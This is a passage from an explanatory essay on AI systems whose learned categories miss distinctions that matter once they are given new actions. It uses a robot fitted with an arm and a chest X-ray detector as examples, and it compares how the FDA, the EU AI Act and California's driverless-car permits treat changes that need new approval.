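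Until the robot passes, the firm can leave the arm switched off or let it push only objects that carry a special tag. It could also add a monitor, but the monitor must not depend on the distinction the robot fails to make. A heat sensor that cuts the arm's power near a warm body could work when the camera network fails, unlike a program that reads the network's "obstacle" label.

Average loss is a poor guide to which option is safe enough. Steering around every obstacle has a loss of 0.1. If the robot halts for the people it recognises, pushes everything else and fails to recognise a fraction p of people, its average loss is:

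(1/2,000) × p × 1,000 = 0.5p

By this measure, pushing scores better than steering until the robot hits one person in five (p = 0.2). The firm therefore needs a separate limit on how often the robot may hit someone, and should set it before the trials begin.

### Distinctions nobody has thought of

The main objection to this check is that nobody can list a distinction they haven't thought of. A team that didn't know how many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain would have left drains off its list, and steps 3 to 7 test only what is on the list.

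Records of past incidents can supply some of the missing pairs. A firm fitting arms to its robots can find out what other firms' arms have hit or nearly hit. But an incident enters the records only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt and has reported it. A team may also draw too narrow a lesson from the records. After reading about a robot that pushed over an occupied stepladder, it might add stepladders to its list and forget scaffolding.

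Another source is a review of errors that recur in one subgroup, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains. This works only if the system is already making errors. Before the robot had an arm, it halted correctly for both people and mannequins, so there were no errors to review. The firm can instead run the new software in the new building with the arm disconnected and have people review what the robot would have pushed. The reviewers still have to recognise which pushes would have been harmful, but that is easier when they can see a picture of the obstacle than when they have to imagine every obstacle in advance.

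Releasing the system in stages limits the harm from anything the firm has missed, provided each stage is long enough for the problem to appear. If a dangerous kind of obstacle makes up 1 in 100,000 obstacles, a trial with 10,000 obstacles has only about a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 obstacles. A firm that expands after a fixed number of weeks may therefore have learned very little about rare cases. It would be better to expand only after the robot has handled a set number of each kind of obstacle on the list, though this still does not cover kinds that nobody has listed.

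*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for distinctions that nobody has listed. A residual is any part of the observations that a system's representation doesn't adequately account for. Most residuals may be noise, but a structured residual follows a pattern, such as recurring in one subgroup or context. The paper proposes treating structured residuals as a warning that the representation may be too coarse.

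The robot could produce such a warning even before it had an arm. Suppose its software assumes that obstacles stay where they are, but about 1 in 2,000 is gone when the robot looks again a minute later, with no record of anyone moving it. A review of the robot's errors would find nothing, because it halted correctly every time. But someone who looked at the pictures of the missing obstacles would quickly see that they were people or animals that had walked away, which don't fit the category "obstacle".

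A structured residual does not by itself show that the representation is at fault. Raynal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 95% accurate overall but keeps failing on one small subgroup, even after retraining. There are at least four possible explanations:

- the labels for the subgroup are unreliable;
- the subgroup differs from the training data;
- the errors depend on some context that the data leave out;
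- the representation merges things that need separating in this subgroup.

To choose between the explanations, they suggest verifying the labels independently, measuring the missing context and testing a richer representation on the same cases. If the errors remain after the first two checks and the richer representation removes them, the fourth explanation becomes more likely. In a contrasting example, errors rise after someone replaces a sensor, and correcting the sensor's readings removes them, so the representation was adequate. When the evidence can't distinguish between the explanations, the investigators should say that the cause is undetermined.

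This is a sensible practice, but it is still a proposal. Raynal and colleagues describe a benchmark for it and list results that would count against it, such as many more false alarms than existing tools produce, but they report no test results. They also acknowledge that it may just be ordinary model checking under a new name. It also can't reveal a distinction that leaves no trace in the recorded data. For example, if a hobbyist and a bomb-maker buy the same goods, nothing in a shop's purchase table would separate them.

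The objection therefore stands, although these methods weaken it. The best protection against distinctions nobody has thought of is to choose new actions that do little harm to anything in the category. If the firm fits an arm too weak to injure or topple a person, it still needs to check for occupied stepladders, but failing to recognise someone on the ground is less dangerous. Actions that people can quickly undo have a similar advantage.

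### Changes that need new approval

Some rules already require developers to get new approval or make a new assessment when a system's use changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to AI software by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

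The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the pneumothorax case. A manufacturer has software that detects misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves those images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer retrains the model on the same images to detect pneumothorax as well, and the new function matches the old one in sensitivity and specificity. The change still needs a new submission because the plan did not include it. This is the right result because good average scores on an old collection of images would not show whether the model detects pneumothorax in untreated patients. In another example, software that analyses skin lesions for doctors needs a new submission before patients can use it themselves, even though the analysis would stay the same.

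The FDA recommends that a plan cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. It suggests that manufacturers consider which high-risk subgroups and unusual or difficult cases they need to test. This covers part of steps 2 to 4. If retraining changes a network's architecture, the manufacturer should justify the change, but in this guidance the FDA does not ask for evidence of what the trained network represents. Regulators are still developing these rules. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also finalised principles for change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

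The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider must give its system a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

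Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that organisations take on these duties, as a provider's obligations, if they substantially modify someone else's system or repurpose it for a high-risk use. An example would be an employer that bought a general chatbot and turned it into a tool for ranking job applicants. The FDA's guidance, by contrast, is addressed to manufacturers.

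The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* says the date for systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Barnes & Thornburg report that systems covered by product-safety law have until 2 August 2028. Shop recommendations are not among the listed areas, so a bookshop that began to sell chemicals would not normally need a new assessment under these rules.

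Providers of high-risk systems will have to document a system's general logic and its main classification choices. This is the closest these rules come to covering internal categories. But a provider could describe the categories it intended without examining which ones the trained network formed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ties permits for driverless cars to an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and other conditions in which a company says its cars can drive themselves. A company needs approval to go beyond that domain. The department can also narrow a permit, as it did when it took Waymo's cars off the freeways. This approach works for new inputs, such as a new type of road, but less well for a fault like the one with school buses, which came from new software on the same kinds of street.

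| | US medical devices | EU high-risk AI | California driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires fresh approval or assessment | A significant change outside the plan, or a new intended use | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Driving beyond the approved conditions |
| Who is responsible | The manufacturer | The provider, or whoever modifies or repurposes the system | The permit holder |
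| Is evidence about internal representations required? | No | No | No |

A company that has found a dangerous failure should have to explain why it expects its repair to work. Probes and causal tests can support that explanation, even though there is a reasonable case for leaving them out. People are harmed by what a system does, and a regulator can judge a behavioural test without understanding the network. The tools for examining representations are also unreliable enough that a company could report an excellent probe score for a distinction its system never uses.

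For now, regulators would gain more by requiring the list of pairs from step 2, with the number of trials and failures for each. They could then see whether a good average included enough of the cases that matter. If the list were public, outsiders could also suggest pairs that the company had missed. A radiologist reading such a list for a pneumothorax detector might well have asked about chest drains.
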